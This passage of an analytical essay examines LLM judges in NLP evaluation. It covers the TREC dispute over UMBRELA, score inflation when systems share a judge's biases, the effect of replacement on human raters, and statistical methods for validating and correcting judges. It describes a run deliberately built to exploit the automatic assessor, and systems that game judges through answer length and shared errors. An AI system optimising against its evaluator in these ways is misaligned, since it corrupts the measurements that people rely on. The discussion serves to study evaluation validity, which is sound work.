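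The assessors were generally stricter than the LLM, but they also made mistakes. For a query about high cancer rates on the "east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent, which UMBRELA had marked as not relevant. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) found such mistakes more widely in an older TREC collection, where the human labels were wrong for most of the passages that a reasoning LLM had apparently accepted in error.

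Clarke and Dietz published their reply in December 2024 and revised it in January 2026. They note that Faggioli and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had already found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and had still argued against abandoning human assessors. The new figure was hardly stronger evidence. As with the WebNLG systems that Huidrom and Belz studied, the overall correlation was high partly because some systems were much worse than the rest. In both cases, the comparison among good systems matters most to a team with a new method. Among the 20 best systems by human assessment, tau was only 0.51, and the LLM and the assessors ranked 24% of pairs in opposite order.

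Clarke and Dietz's other evidence was a system that their own side had built to exploit the automatic assessor. It worked as follows:

1. The team ran 15 ordinary retrieval systems and pooled the top 20 passages from each.
2. GPT-4o graded the pooled passages.
3. GPT-4o then compared the best passages in pairs, and the team ranked them mainly by the results.

This run ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. The team had used GPT-4o, the same model as UMBRELA, but with a different prompt.

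Using an LLM judge inside a retrieval system is not cheating, and often works. Another of the team's runs took a baseline supplied by the organisers and reordered its passages by an LLM's grades. It rose from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. Honest teams therefore have good reason to do this, and Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everybody did. They reordered every run by UMBRELA's own grades and then evaluated the results with the same grades:

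| Systems | Tau with human assessment, original runs | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, tau was −0.40, so the LLM and the assessors ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human assessors.

The low correlations are less conclusive than they look. Good systems differ less from one another, so any noisy method, including a second human assessor, will agree less well on how to rank them. Nobody knows how well two assessors would have agreed on the top 20, because Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the resources to have the same queries graded twice. Clarke and Dietz also acknowledge that 27 queries are few and that the published results had no error bars. Reordering by the same grades also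 made the systems more alike, which would lower tau even with a sound judge. Most of the disagreement about the top 20 predated the reordering.

The inflated scores are better evidence, because noise would not raise twelve systems from about 0.7 to above 0.95. The run that fell from 5th to 28th also supports Clarke and Dietz, though it is a single case and its makers designed it to exploit the judge. In 2024, when few systems contained a similar judge, Upadhyay and colleagues showed that an LLM could separate good systems from bad ones. Their data do not support full replacement, because people also need TREC's collections to rank systems built later.

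### Why validation expires

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), turns this into a general argument about evaluation:

1. Researchers find that an LLM judge agrees with people on the systems of the day, few of which contain such a judge.
2. Developers discover that a similar judge improves their systems, by ranking documents or filtering training data, for example. People confirm that the improvement is real.
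3. More and more of the systems on the leaderboard therefore share the judge's standards, including its mistakes.
4. The judge now partly rewards systems for resembling it. The original comparison with people no longer applies, but the leaderboard looks as healthy as before.

A system that uses the judge to choose its answers can truly improve and still get an inflated score. Suppose its answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the judge adds an error of the same size, which is the same each time it scores the same text. The system writes 16 answers to each question and submits the one the judge scores highest. On average, this answer will score 1.25 points above the system's typical answer, but only half of that gain, about 0.62 points, is real. The rest is error, because picking the highest score favors answers that the judge overrates. A rival whose answers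 are truly 0.8 points better than that typical answer would lose under this judge, despite being the better system.

Training on a judge's verdicts, which Chehbouni and colleagues warn about, could have the same effect. Awuni and colleagues mention research on "preference leakage", in which the judge is related to the source of a system's training data.

Soboroff (2024) separately objects in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that an LLM that supplies the right answers also sets a ceiling on measured performance. If a new system finds relevant passages that the LLM fails to recognise, the evaluation counts those passages as errors. This can happen even if the system and judge are unrelated. Human assessors also set a ceiling, as the mistaken labels in the older TREC collection suggest, but they may recognise good passages that an LLM misses.

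Dietz concludes that a judge's scores are valid only for the data, human judgements and kinds of systems researchers tested it on, and that each evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgements of current systems. This is a prediction, since no study has tracked a judge's agreement with people over several years as systems adopted similar judges. The simulation at TREC was a worst case, because real developers don't have the exact grades that will decide their score. But the mechanism can operate even when developers act in good faith, and step 2 has already happened.

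### Other families, panels and hidden prompts

One remedy is to use a judge from a model family that none of the systems uses. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues recommend this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), but warn that different families learn from overlapping text and may share biases. In the invented case, a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would measure a gain of 0.62 points and rank the rival correctly. If the two judges' errors correlated at 0.5, it would measure a gain of 0.94, and the rival would still lose. Researchers would also have to agree not to build systems with the judge's family, which is unlikely if that family performs well.

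A panel of several LLM judges can reduce self-preference if no judge votes on systems from its own family, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues suggest. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel with one judge from each of four model families and a panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate.

A panel does much less to reduce errors that its members share. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli on nine judges whose errors were so alike that the panel amounted to about two independent votes. By the usual formula for averaging, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of any two judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

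Organisers can also hide the judge's prompt and identity, which makes deliberate gaming harder. But the run that UMBRELA ranked 5th used a different prompt from the judge's, so it didn't need the exact wording. Hiding the model may help more, though developers can guess that it is one of a few leading models, and a system may share the judge's preferences by accident.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a University of New Hampshire summary of Dietz's argument, dismisses all these safeguards on the grounds that developers can build into a system anything that organisers can build into an evaluator. They can train against a panel or vary their own prompts. On this view, human judgement is the only thing developers can't build in.

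Developers can train a model on past human ratings, and systems can learn to please people with confident or flattering text. But developers can't use a judgement that nobody has made yet. A new LLM judge that they have never seen has some of the same advantage, as long as its errors differ from those of the judges they used. Safeguards such as an unseen judge therefore reduce the problem, but only people can show by how much, because LLM judges may agree because they share an error.

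### From search results to generated text

Some of these lessons apply less directly to generated text. A retrieval system chooses from existing passages, so it can adopt a judge's grades outright and come close to a perfect score. A system that writes summaries can't have a judge grade every possible summary, but it can have the judge pick the best of several drafts, as in the invented case, or learn from the judge's verdicts. Both methods should inflate scores more slowly than in the TREC simulation, but nobody seems to have run a comparable simulation for summaries or dialogue.

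In other respects, generated text is more vulnerable than search results. The passages in a search result usually come from people or other systems, so a judge can't favour the retrieval system's own wording. A generated answer is written entirely by the system being judged, which can also optimise its length and tone. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling the length of an answer was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places. A system trained on such verdicts would learn to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text was useful.

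Related judges have already caused problems in practice. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues describe Valence, a company that offers AI workplace coaching. Its LLM judge tended to rate conversations higher than human assessors did, so the company now uses different LLMs to write and to score, and calibrates the scores against human labels. It expects new difficulties if it trains the system on the judge's scores.

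Human ratings of generated text are also harder to reuse than relevance grades in search. A passage's grade for a query still applies when a new search system finds the same passage, but a new summariser writes summaries that nobody has rated. Researchers therefore tend to test judges on old ratings of old texts. SummEval's summaries all date from 2020 or earlier, before the models that now serve as judges, so agreement with its experts is weak evidence of how a judge will treat texts written by models in its own family.

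## What replacement does to the people who rate

Dietz wants fresh human judgements for every evaluation cycle. Most of the people who could supply them work by the task or on short contracts, and they may lose much of that work to LLM judges. Whether this wrongs them depends on how much work they lose, how harmful the work was, whether rating gave them any say over the systems, and what researchers owe them.

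### Who the raters are and what they earn

NLP researchers use crowdworkers, freelancers, students, colleagues and sometimes specialists. Nobody knows the proportions, because most papers don't explain how they recruited raters. Technology companies hire similar people in much larger numbers to rate chatbots' answers and write examples for training. Pay varies widely:

| Raters | Pay |
|---|---|
| SummEval's crowdworkers | About $12 an hour |
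| Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters | £9.95 an hour on average |
| One of Chiang and Lee's English teachers | $140 for 200 stories, or 70 cents each |
| US data workers in a union survey | $15 an hour (median) |
| Raters of Google's AI, hired through subcontractors | $18 to $22 an hour |
| Raters of Google's AI, hired directly by the main contractor | $28 to $32 an hour |
| Writers who train AI models | Advertised at $45 an hour and up |

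The figures for Google's raters come from Goreja's *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (2025). The advertisement comes from 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI. The survey of 160 people is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

Hourly rates make these jobs look better than they are. The median worker in the survey had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the hourly rate to about $13.60. A quarter relied on public assistance. These figures may not be typical, because a union helped run the survey and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. Pay can be worse elsewhere. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies,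 cites reports of very low wages among Kenyan data workers, and of workers in the Philippines who said they earned less than the legal minimum.

There seem to be no figures on how much of this work comes from research, but the share must be small. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the training-data company Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If researchers spent $2,000 on raters (the most that ReproHum would pay to repeat an evaluation) for each of 2,000 NLP papers a year, the yearly total would be $4 million, about what Mercor pays in a day. Mercor's contractors do more than rate texts, but Mercor is only one of several such companies. NLP researchers' choices about their own evaluations therefore directly affect few incomes, though they may affect more people when companies adopt the methods researchers develop.

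### How much work automation has taken

The total amount of rating work in research may not have fallen. In Yang and colleagues' data, the share of papers with a human evaluation dropped from 51% to 43%. The number of papers would have to grow by about 19% to offset that drop, and NLP conferences have grown by much more. However, each evaluation may now use fewer raters.

The evidence that raters have lost work comes from industry. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Goreja, summarising an investigation by WIRED, reports that most of them worked through GlobalLogic, a company that had hired up to 2,000 "super raters" for Google. One worker who asked why was told only that the project was ramping down. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over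 the rating.

Many of the workers believed they had instead lost their jobs for complaining about pay and conditions, and two filed retaliation complaints with the US labour board. Tom's Hardware adds that it was unclear whether the automatic rater was good enough to do their work. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment conditions. Responding to a separate Guardian report, quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Google said that raters' scores help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The layoffs are well documented, and the documents are fairly good evidence that somebody was building an automatic rater, but nobody has shown that it replaced these 200 people or that the layoffs were a punishment.

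In March 2026, Meta announced that new LLM-based tools "consistently perform better" than its existing ways of enforcing content rules, and that it would rely less on outside moderators (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). Moderators' work is similar to rating text for NLP research, since they read a text and judge it against written rules.

A month later, Covalen, a Dublin contractor for Meta, told staff that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation. The Journal reports three explanations. Managers cited "business conditions". The union blamed the cost of Meta's AI investments, which is different from saying that AI can do the work. Meta repeated its plan to use more advanced AI and fewer outside suppliers. *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a record of the cuts by the EU agency Eurofound, also attributes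 them to Meta's reduced reliance on suppliers. However, Meta's explanation concerns content enforcement, while most of the jobs were in annotation. Some European moderation work has also gone to people elsewhere, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026).

Other cuts look more like a change in the kind of workers companies want. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reports that the AI company xAI laid off at least 500 generalist annotators while planning to expand its specialist team tenfold. Amazon's decision to close Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 is also weak evidence of automation. The notice quoted by FlowingData mentions only a regular review of services. An organiser of the site's workers blamed years of low investment and competition from newer platforms, according to The Next Web's *Amazon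 is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that some people still worked there more or less full time.

Automated rating also creates work for people who define good answers. 凤凰网 describes Katya, a writer who lost content-marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. An LLM judge can apply such criteria to any number of texts. Katya liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting.

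The people who get the newer work may not be those who lost the older kind. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people doing it. Someone who used to label images for a few cents each can't easily become a specialist in contract law.

Statements about why jobs disappear deserve some suspicion. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, discusses "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) calls the evidence behind such claims patchy. With raters, companies may instead understate AI's role, since a company that has asked people to train their own replacement has good reason not to say so.

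### Sparing people from harmful material

Chiang and Lee argue that LLM judges can spare people from violent or hateful texts, and for some kinds of rating this argument is strong. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites clinical evidence of symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among people who label graphic or hateful text. Kenyan data workers have also complained of exposure to unsafe content. Many such workers have little help if they become ill. In the US survey, only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

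But the argument covers only a small part of NLP evaluation, since hardly anyone suffers from reading news summaries or translations. The risk also depends on exposure. People who label abuse all day for months are exposed to far more than someone who rates 50 rude comments for a research paper, so evidence about the first group shouldn't be applied directly to the second.

When an LLM judge replaces raters on unpleasant tasks, they avoid the work but lose the income from it. Suppose a team needs toxicity ratings for 10,000 comments, and it has people rate 500 to test an LLM judge, which then rates the other 9,500. The raters read 95% fewer hateful comments and earn 95% less from the project. A rater who has other work may welcome this, but one without savings may prefer to keep the unpleasant job. Researchers can't tell which is better for the raters without asking them.

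Researchers can also reduce harm by warning raters beforehand, limiting the number of disturbing texts per session, letting raters stop without losing pay for the work they have done, and providing counselling. Raters then keep the income, but they still see some disturbing texts. For extreme material, an LLM judge that works well seems clearly better, provided that people still check a sample. Researchers still have to test the judge first, since the models in JUDGE-BENCH did badly on safety, though newer models seem much better at rating toxicity.

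### The loss of a say

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, argue that replacing people can be wrong even if a model gives the same answers they would. They reviewed 16 proposals to use LLMs in place of human participants, in fields from psychology to marketing. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight promised more demographic diversity, and six aimed to protect people from harm. One of the 16 was Chiang and Lee's experiment, which Agnew and colleagues classed as favoring substitution, although Chiang and Lee had said they did not want to replace human evaluation.

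Agnew and colleagues first raise practical problems, such as false statements and the difficulty of simulating minority opinions. They accept that better models may solve these. Their main objection is that substitution conflicts with three values:

- **Representation** means that a project reflects people's interests and responds when those interests change. A model may reproduce what people once wrote, but those people can't correct it.
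- **Inclusion** means that participants have some power. They can withhold their data, leave, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist. An LLM won't do any of this on their behalf, so control passes to the developers.
- **Understanding** depends on researchers' ability to imagine themselves in a participant's place. Agnew and colleagues picture an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges a mouse, which registers a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. The researcher has a number but no reason to think that it expresses a preference.

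The alien example helps explain what an LLM judge's enjoyment score lacks. It is less relevant to factual errors, because a researcher can check whether a date in a summary is wrong without imagining anyone's experience.

The argument about power is convincing for participants who can influence a project, but most raters can't, so replacing them takes little power away. A crowdworker who scores the fluency of 20 summaries doesn't choose the question, see the results or decide what happens to the system. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise projects that call people participants without giving them any influence. Google's raters had far more at stake but also had little power. They tried to form a union and alleged that their employers suppressed the effort.

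Even so, raters who are replaced lose the chance to refuse a task or tell a reporter about it. The public learned about conditions at GlobalLogic because raters spoke to reporters. Raters lose more when the system will govern their own lives. If a forum uses toxicity ratings to decide which posts to remove, members of a group that often receives abuse have a good claim to take part in the rating, and asking a model to imagine their answers isn't enough. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking the people concerned whether they want to give up their role. None of the technical comparisons between raters and judges includes this step.

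### Whose judgements a model reproduces

An LLM judge learns from text written disproportionately by some people. Agnew and colleagues cite evidence that models most readily simulate the opinions of liberal, highly educated people with high incomes, and have trouble simulating those of older, religious or widowed people. That evidence comes from early models and opinion surveys, so it doesn't show that a current judge would rate summaries as wealthy, highly educated people would. But researchers have reason to check for this bias when ratings depend on values. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also concludes that LLMs can complement human participants but can't replace them.

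Few studies have made this check for LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have studied social bias widely in LLMs but not extensively in LLM judges. Research across languages has a similar gap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* began with 650 NLP papers mentioning LLM judges, and only 33 were left to review after the search was limited to multilingual work and languages with few digital resources.

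Agreement with the average human rating can't settle whether an LLM judge should replace the raters, because an average doesn't show how they disagreed. Suppose that 12 of 15 raters give a remark 2 out of 7 for toxicity, and the other three, who belong to the group it refers to, give it 6. The average is 2.8. A judge that also gives 2.8 matches the average exactly, but its score doesn't show the split. Neither does a paper that reports only the human average, but anyone with the individual ratings can still find it.

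Attitudes also change after a model's training ends. Agnew and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text from before 2018, which would miss the rise in social media users' concern about privacy that year. Keeping up with these changes conflicts with reproducibility, because a team that stores an open-weight judge so that others can repeat its evaluation also preserves the attitudes in the judge's training data.

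Human panels aren't representative by default either. Three English teachers or five Mechanical Turk workers can't represent all readers, and many papers report so little about recruitment that nobody can tell whom their raters resemble. Keeping human raters makes representation possible, but researchers still have to choose the right people.

### What research rules require

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the main NLP conferences, has authors complete a checklist on responsible research. If they used human annotators, it asks whether they reported:

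- the full instructions, including warnings about risks;
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live;
- how they obtained consent;
- whether an ethics board approved the study or declared it exempt;
- the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.

The checklist is mainly about disclosure. It doesn't set a minimum wage, and authors can answer "no" and explain why. Chiang and Lee, for example, published their instructions and recruitment details, argued that the pay was reasonable, and told the teachers that their responses would help assess AI models. Their institution had no ethics board, so none reviewed the plan. A board might have asked why they had the teachers review some of ChatGPT's ratings without saying that an AI had produced them. The omission was minor, but it meant the teachers couldn't give informed consent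 to that part of the study.

Legal rules on human research may not cover raters. US federal rules protect people about whom researchers collect information, but someone who rates a summary mostly provides information about the summary. It can therefore be unclear whether a rating study counts as research on human subjects, though a study of how raters from different backgrounds respond to insults much more clearly does.

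Neither the checklist nor the federal rules require researchers to use human raters or consult those they replace. A team that uses only an LLM judge has no raters' pay or consent to report. This is reasonable in itself, but it gives researchers another reason to avoid hiring people, besides saving time and money.

### Is there a duty to keep paying raters?

Suppose that a model really can rate summaries as well as the crowdworkers whom a lab has used for years. An argument that the lab should keep paying them needs three premises:

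1. Human ratings made LLM judges possible, because developers trained models on people's judgements and researchers used such judgements to test them.
2. People who gain from others' work owe them a share of the gains, especially when those others are poor and have few alternatives.
3. Buying more ratings is the right way for researchers to pay this share.

The opposite argument starts from the purpose of research money:

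1. Funders provide the money to find things out.
2. If the model's ratings are equally good, human ratings add no knowledge.
3. Researchers owe people fair treatment for the work they do, but don't owe them work that nobody needs.
4. Governments should support people who lose their jobs, because they can help all of them and not just those who happened to work for a lab.

The first argument fails mainly at its third premise. The ratings that helped build today's judges came from so many people that a lab hiring new crowdworkers next year will mostly pay others. The work would also be pointless, and a person who spent a week carefully rating summaries might be insulted to learn that the researchers had wanted only to provide an income.

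The second argument also has weaknesses. Its second premise assumes the model's ratings are as good as human ratings, which most papers don't show. It also treats ratings only as information, a view Agnew and colleagues would reject when a system affects the people who rate it. The fourth premise is reassuring to a researcher in a country with generous unemployment benefits, but a Kenyan who loses work for an American company has no claim on the American government.

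On balance, researchers have no general duty to keep buying ratings that a model can supply equally well, but they do have duties to the people they still hire. They should pay these raters properly, which is easier if an LLM judge does most of the rating. At Chiang and Lee's prices, a team saves about $135 on every 200 stories and could spend some of that on better pay for the raters who check the judge. Researchers should also tell raters if their answers will help test or train an automatic replacement, because people can decide whether to accept such work only if they know. In the US survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs.

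Whoever hires raters owes more to those who depend on the work. A freelancer who rates stories for one week can reasonably expect fair pay and an honest description of the job. A contractor who has rated chatbots full time for a year has planned around that income, so the company that ends the work also owes them at least proper notice and a truthful reason.

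## When an LLM judge can stand in for people

Researchers can't know whether an LLM judge works on a new task until they have compared its ratings with people's on that task. Huidrom and Belz point out that this comparison brings back the cost of human ratings, which the judge was supposed to remove. How serious this problem is depends on how many human ratings the comparison needs and how many the judge then replaces.

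Suppose a team wants three raters per text and tests a judge on 100 texts, which takes 300 ratings. A full evaluation of ten systems with 200 texts each would take 6,000 human ratings, so using the judge saves 95% of them. If the evaluation covers only two systems with 50 texts each, the test takes as many ratings as the whole evaluation, so the judge saves none. Some published evaluations are about that small. In one study that Huidrom and Belz examined, raters judged summaries of ten meetings, and in another they judged 20 basketball summaries from each of ten systems.

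Comparing an LLM judge with human raters costs little for ordinary texts. One of Chiang and Lee's teachers charged 70 cents a story, and at that rate 300 ratings cost $210. Doctors or lawyers would charge far more, and a team working in 18 languages has to pay for 18 comparisons. A team could spread the cost by using one judge for several papers, but the comparison goes out of date as systems change.

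A team can use a small number of human ratings to decide whether the judge can replace a rater. Or it can keep those ratings in the result and use them to correct the judge's average.

### A test for replacing a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who rate the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. With three experts and 100 summaries, it works as follows:

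1. Leave out expert A. For each summary, measure how far A's score is from the scores of experts B and C, and how far the LLM's score is from them.
2. Count the summaries on which the LLM is at least as close to B and C as A is, and those on which A is at least as close as the LLM. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from A's share, because the LLM is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 10 for crowdworkers.
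4. Use a t-test to check whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than A's reduced share. If it is, the LLM beats A.
5. Do the same for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

The size of the allowance can decide whether an LLM passes. Suppose A is closer on 30 summaries, the LLM is closer on 25, and they tie on 45. Ties count for both, so A's share is 75% and the LLM's is 70%. Subtracting the 20-point allowance for experts lowers A's share to 55%, which is significantly lower than 70%, so the LLM beats A even though A is closer to the other experts more often. If the results for B and C are the same, the LLM passes. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it would fail. In experiments with four models, nearly all of them failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance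 was below 5 points, and nearly all passed when it was above 30.

Calderon and colleagues give a judge the largest allowance when it is compared with experts, because experts are expensive and reliable. This makes sense for planning a budget, but readers of a paper care about how wrong its scores are, and a low price doesn't make a judge more accurate. Calderon and colleagues accept other allowances if researchers justify them, for example by how much harm mistakes would do. A team should choose its allowance before it sees the results.

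They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. With four rated examples added to the prompt, two models passed on a ninth, SummEval. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' replies, a task close to what many LLM judges do in practice. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the expert majority 68% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (66%). That dataset has only 120 items, so a larger one might have given a different result.

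The judges' success also varied between qualities within a dataset. In one dataset, experts had rated ten qualities of LLMs' replies to young queer people seeking emotional support. All six judge models passed for sensitivity, only one or two passed for each of five other qualities, and none passed for the remaining four. Researchers therefore have to test a judge on each quality they report.

The test can also pass a bad judge. SummEval's experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency. Most of the models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and failed. Mistral 7B gave mostly 5s, as the experts had, and passed, although its scores across SummEval's four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A program that gave every summary a 5 would probably pass too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases. They also warn that a team could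 help a judge pass by comparing it with weak raters, so they want researchers to report how well the raters agreed.

The original test assumes that the same people rate all the texts, which seldom happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one rating of each text with the LLM's, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the people have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the LLM included has to be reliably above 0.56. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the raters agree too little to provide a standard for the LLM to match.

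The study tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. In the standard setting, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) passed the test. When each judge used the best of five prompting techniques, 95 passed (47%). Part of that increase may be luck, because a judge with five prompts has five chances to pass. A team that tries several prompts should use some of its human ratings to choose one and run the test on the rest.

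Passing either test means that the LLM can do the work of one rater, but not that it can replace a panel of three or that it treats all systems alike. Suppose it scores system X's texts a quarter of a point too high and system Y's a quarter of a point too low. These errors are small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters, so the LLM could pass on a mixture of their texts. But it would still rank X above Y whenever Y was better by less than half a point.

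### Correcting the judge's average

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case for right-or-wrong verdicts. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of a system's answers, its average for that system can be up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. Two systems would have to differ by more than 30 points before the agreement rate alone guaranteed their order. The worst case is rare in practice, but leading systems often differ by only one or two points.

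Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human ratings to correct an LLM judge's mean score. The judge scores a large set of texts, and both the judge and people score a small random sample of the same kind of texts. Researchers then subtract the judge's average error on the small sample (its score minus the human score) from its mean on the large set.

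For example, suppose that an LLM judge scores 2,000 outputs from 1 to 5, with a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A separate 200 outputs get scores from both the judge and people. The people's scores are 0.35 lower on average and have a standard deviation of 1.0. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The corrected mean is 4.10 − 0.35 = 3.75.
2. Its uncertainty comes partly from the judge's scores on the large set, which contribute 0.8²/2,000 = 0.00032 to the variance.
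3. The rest comes from the estimate of the judge's error. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, they contribute 0.5²/200 = 0.00125.
4. The variances add up to 0.00157. The square root is 0.040, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.08.

The 200 human ratings alone would give a margin of 1.96 × 1.0/√200, or about 0.14. Without the judge, the team would need about 640 human ratings to reduce the margin to 0.08, so the judge replaces about 440 of them.

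This saving depends on how closely the judge's ratings match people's from text to text. If the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is about 0.87. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the correlation is about 0.52 and the margin is about 0.13, hardly better than without the judge. With these figures, a correlation below about 0.44 would make the corrected mean less precise than the mean of the human ratings alone. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving a weak judge less weight. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it would reduce the margin from 0.13 to 0.12.

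Having the judge score more outputs hardly helps. Even with a million outputs and a correlation of 0.87, the margin would fall only from 0.08 to 0.07, because the team would still have only 200 human ratings for estimating the judge's error.

To compare two systems, researchers need a human sample for each, since the judge may score one too high and the other too low. With separate samples of 200, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.11 with the better judge, 0.18 with the weaker one and 0.20 with people alone. A lead of 0.15 would exceed the margin only with the better judge. The method also treats the human ratings as correct, so it can't remove the raters' own errors.

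Few teams measure their judge's errors in this way. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat an LLM judge's verdicts as correct or use makeshift remedies such as combining several prompts. The paper proposes a correction that uses the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it accepts 62% of a system's answers, 60% of all the system's answers are good, because 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62%. Researchers still need some human verdicts to estimate the error rates, which may differ from one kind of text to another.

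*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a correction that uses several imperfect sets of machine labels and no human labels. It assumes that the errors in these sets are unrelated among tasks with the same true answer and the same features, such as difficulty. The assumption is risky because LLM judges often make the same mistakes, and the paper recommends methods that use human labels when researchers can collect them.

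### How much a judge can save

For a large enough set of judged texts, the greatest possible saving depends only on the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The judge multiplies the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation across one system's texts:

| Correlation | Greatest possible multiplication | What 200 human ratings are worth at most |
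|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 238 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 313 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 |

In the papers that Yang and colleagues examined, median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. At that level, a team that already has 200 human ratings would gain less precision from adding a judge than from collecting 40 more ratings. This comparison is approximate because the published correlations use different statistics and some compare whole systems. Still, they suggest that the correlation of 0.87 in the example is optimistic for many qualities.

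Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for new systems that are better than the judge. If the judge grades a system's answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly, then r² can't exceed 0.5. In that case, adding the judge's labels with any unbiased correction method helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge rejects 50 of the correct answers and accepts 50 of the incorrect ones, so it's right 90% of the time. It also estimates the system's accuracy at 90%, which is exactly right, but researchers can't know that without human labels. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only 0.44, because half of the answers it rejects are correct. The judge therefore increases the value of the human labels by at most 25%.

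The experimental results match the theory. On the MMLU exam, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the saving came close to a factor of two for some systems but never exceeded it. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier applications of the method, in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

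Better models won't necessarily remove this limit. It concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so a judge from 2026 faces the same difficulty with a system from 2026. However, the proof makes several assumptions:

- Scores are right or wrong. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give probabilities, but the theorem doesn't cover human ratings from 1 to 5.
- Judging is about as hard as the task itself. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, for instance, the limit rises from two to four.
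- Researchers choose the texts for human rating at random. More careful selection can help a little, though in the experiments it rarely saved more than a factor of two for leading systems.

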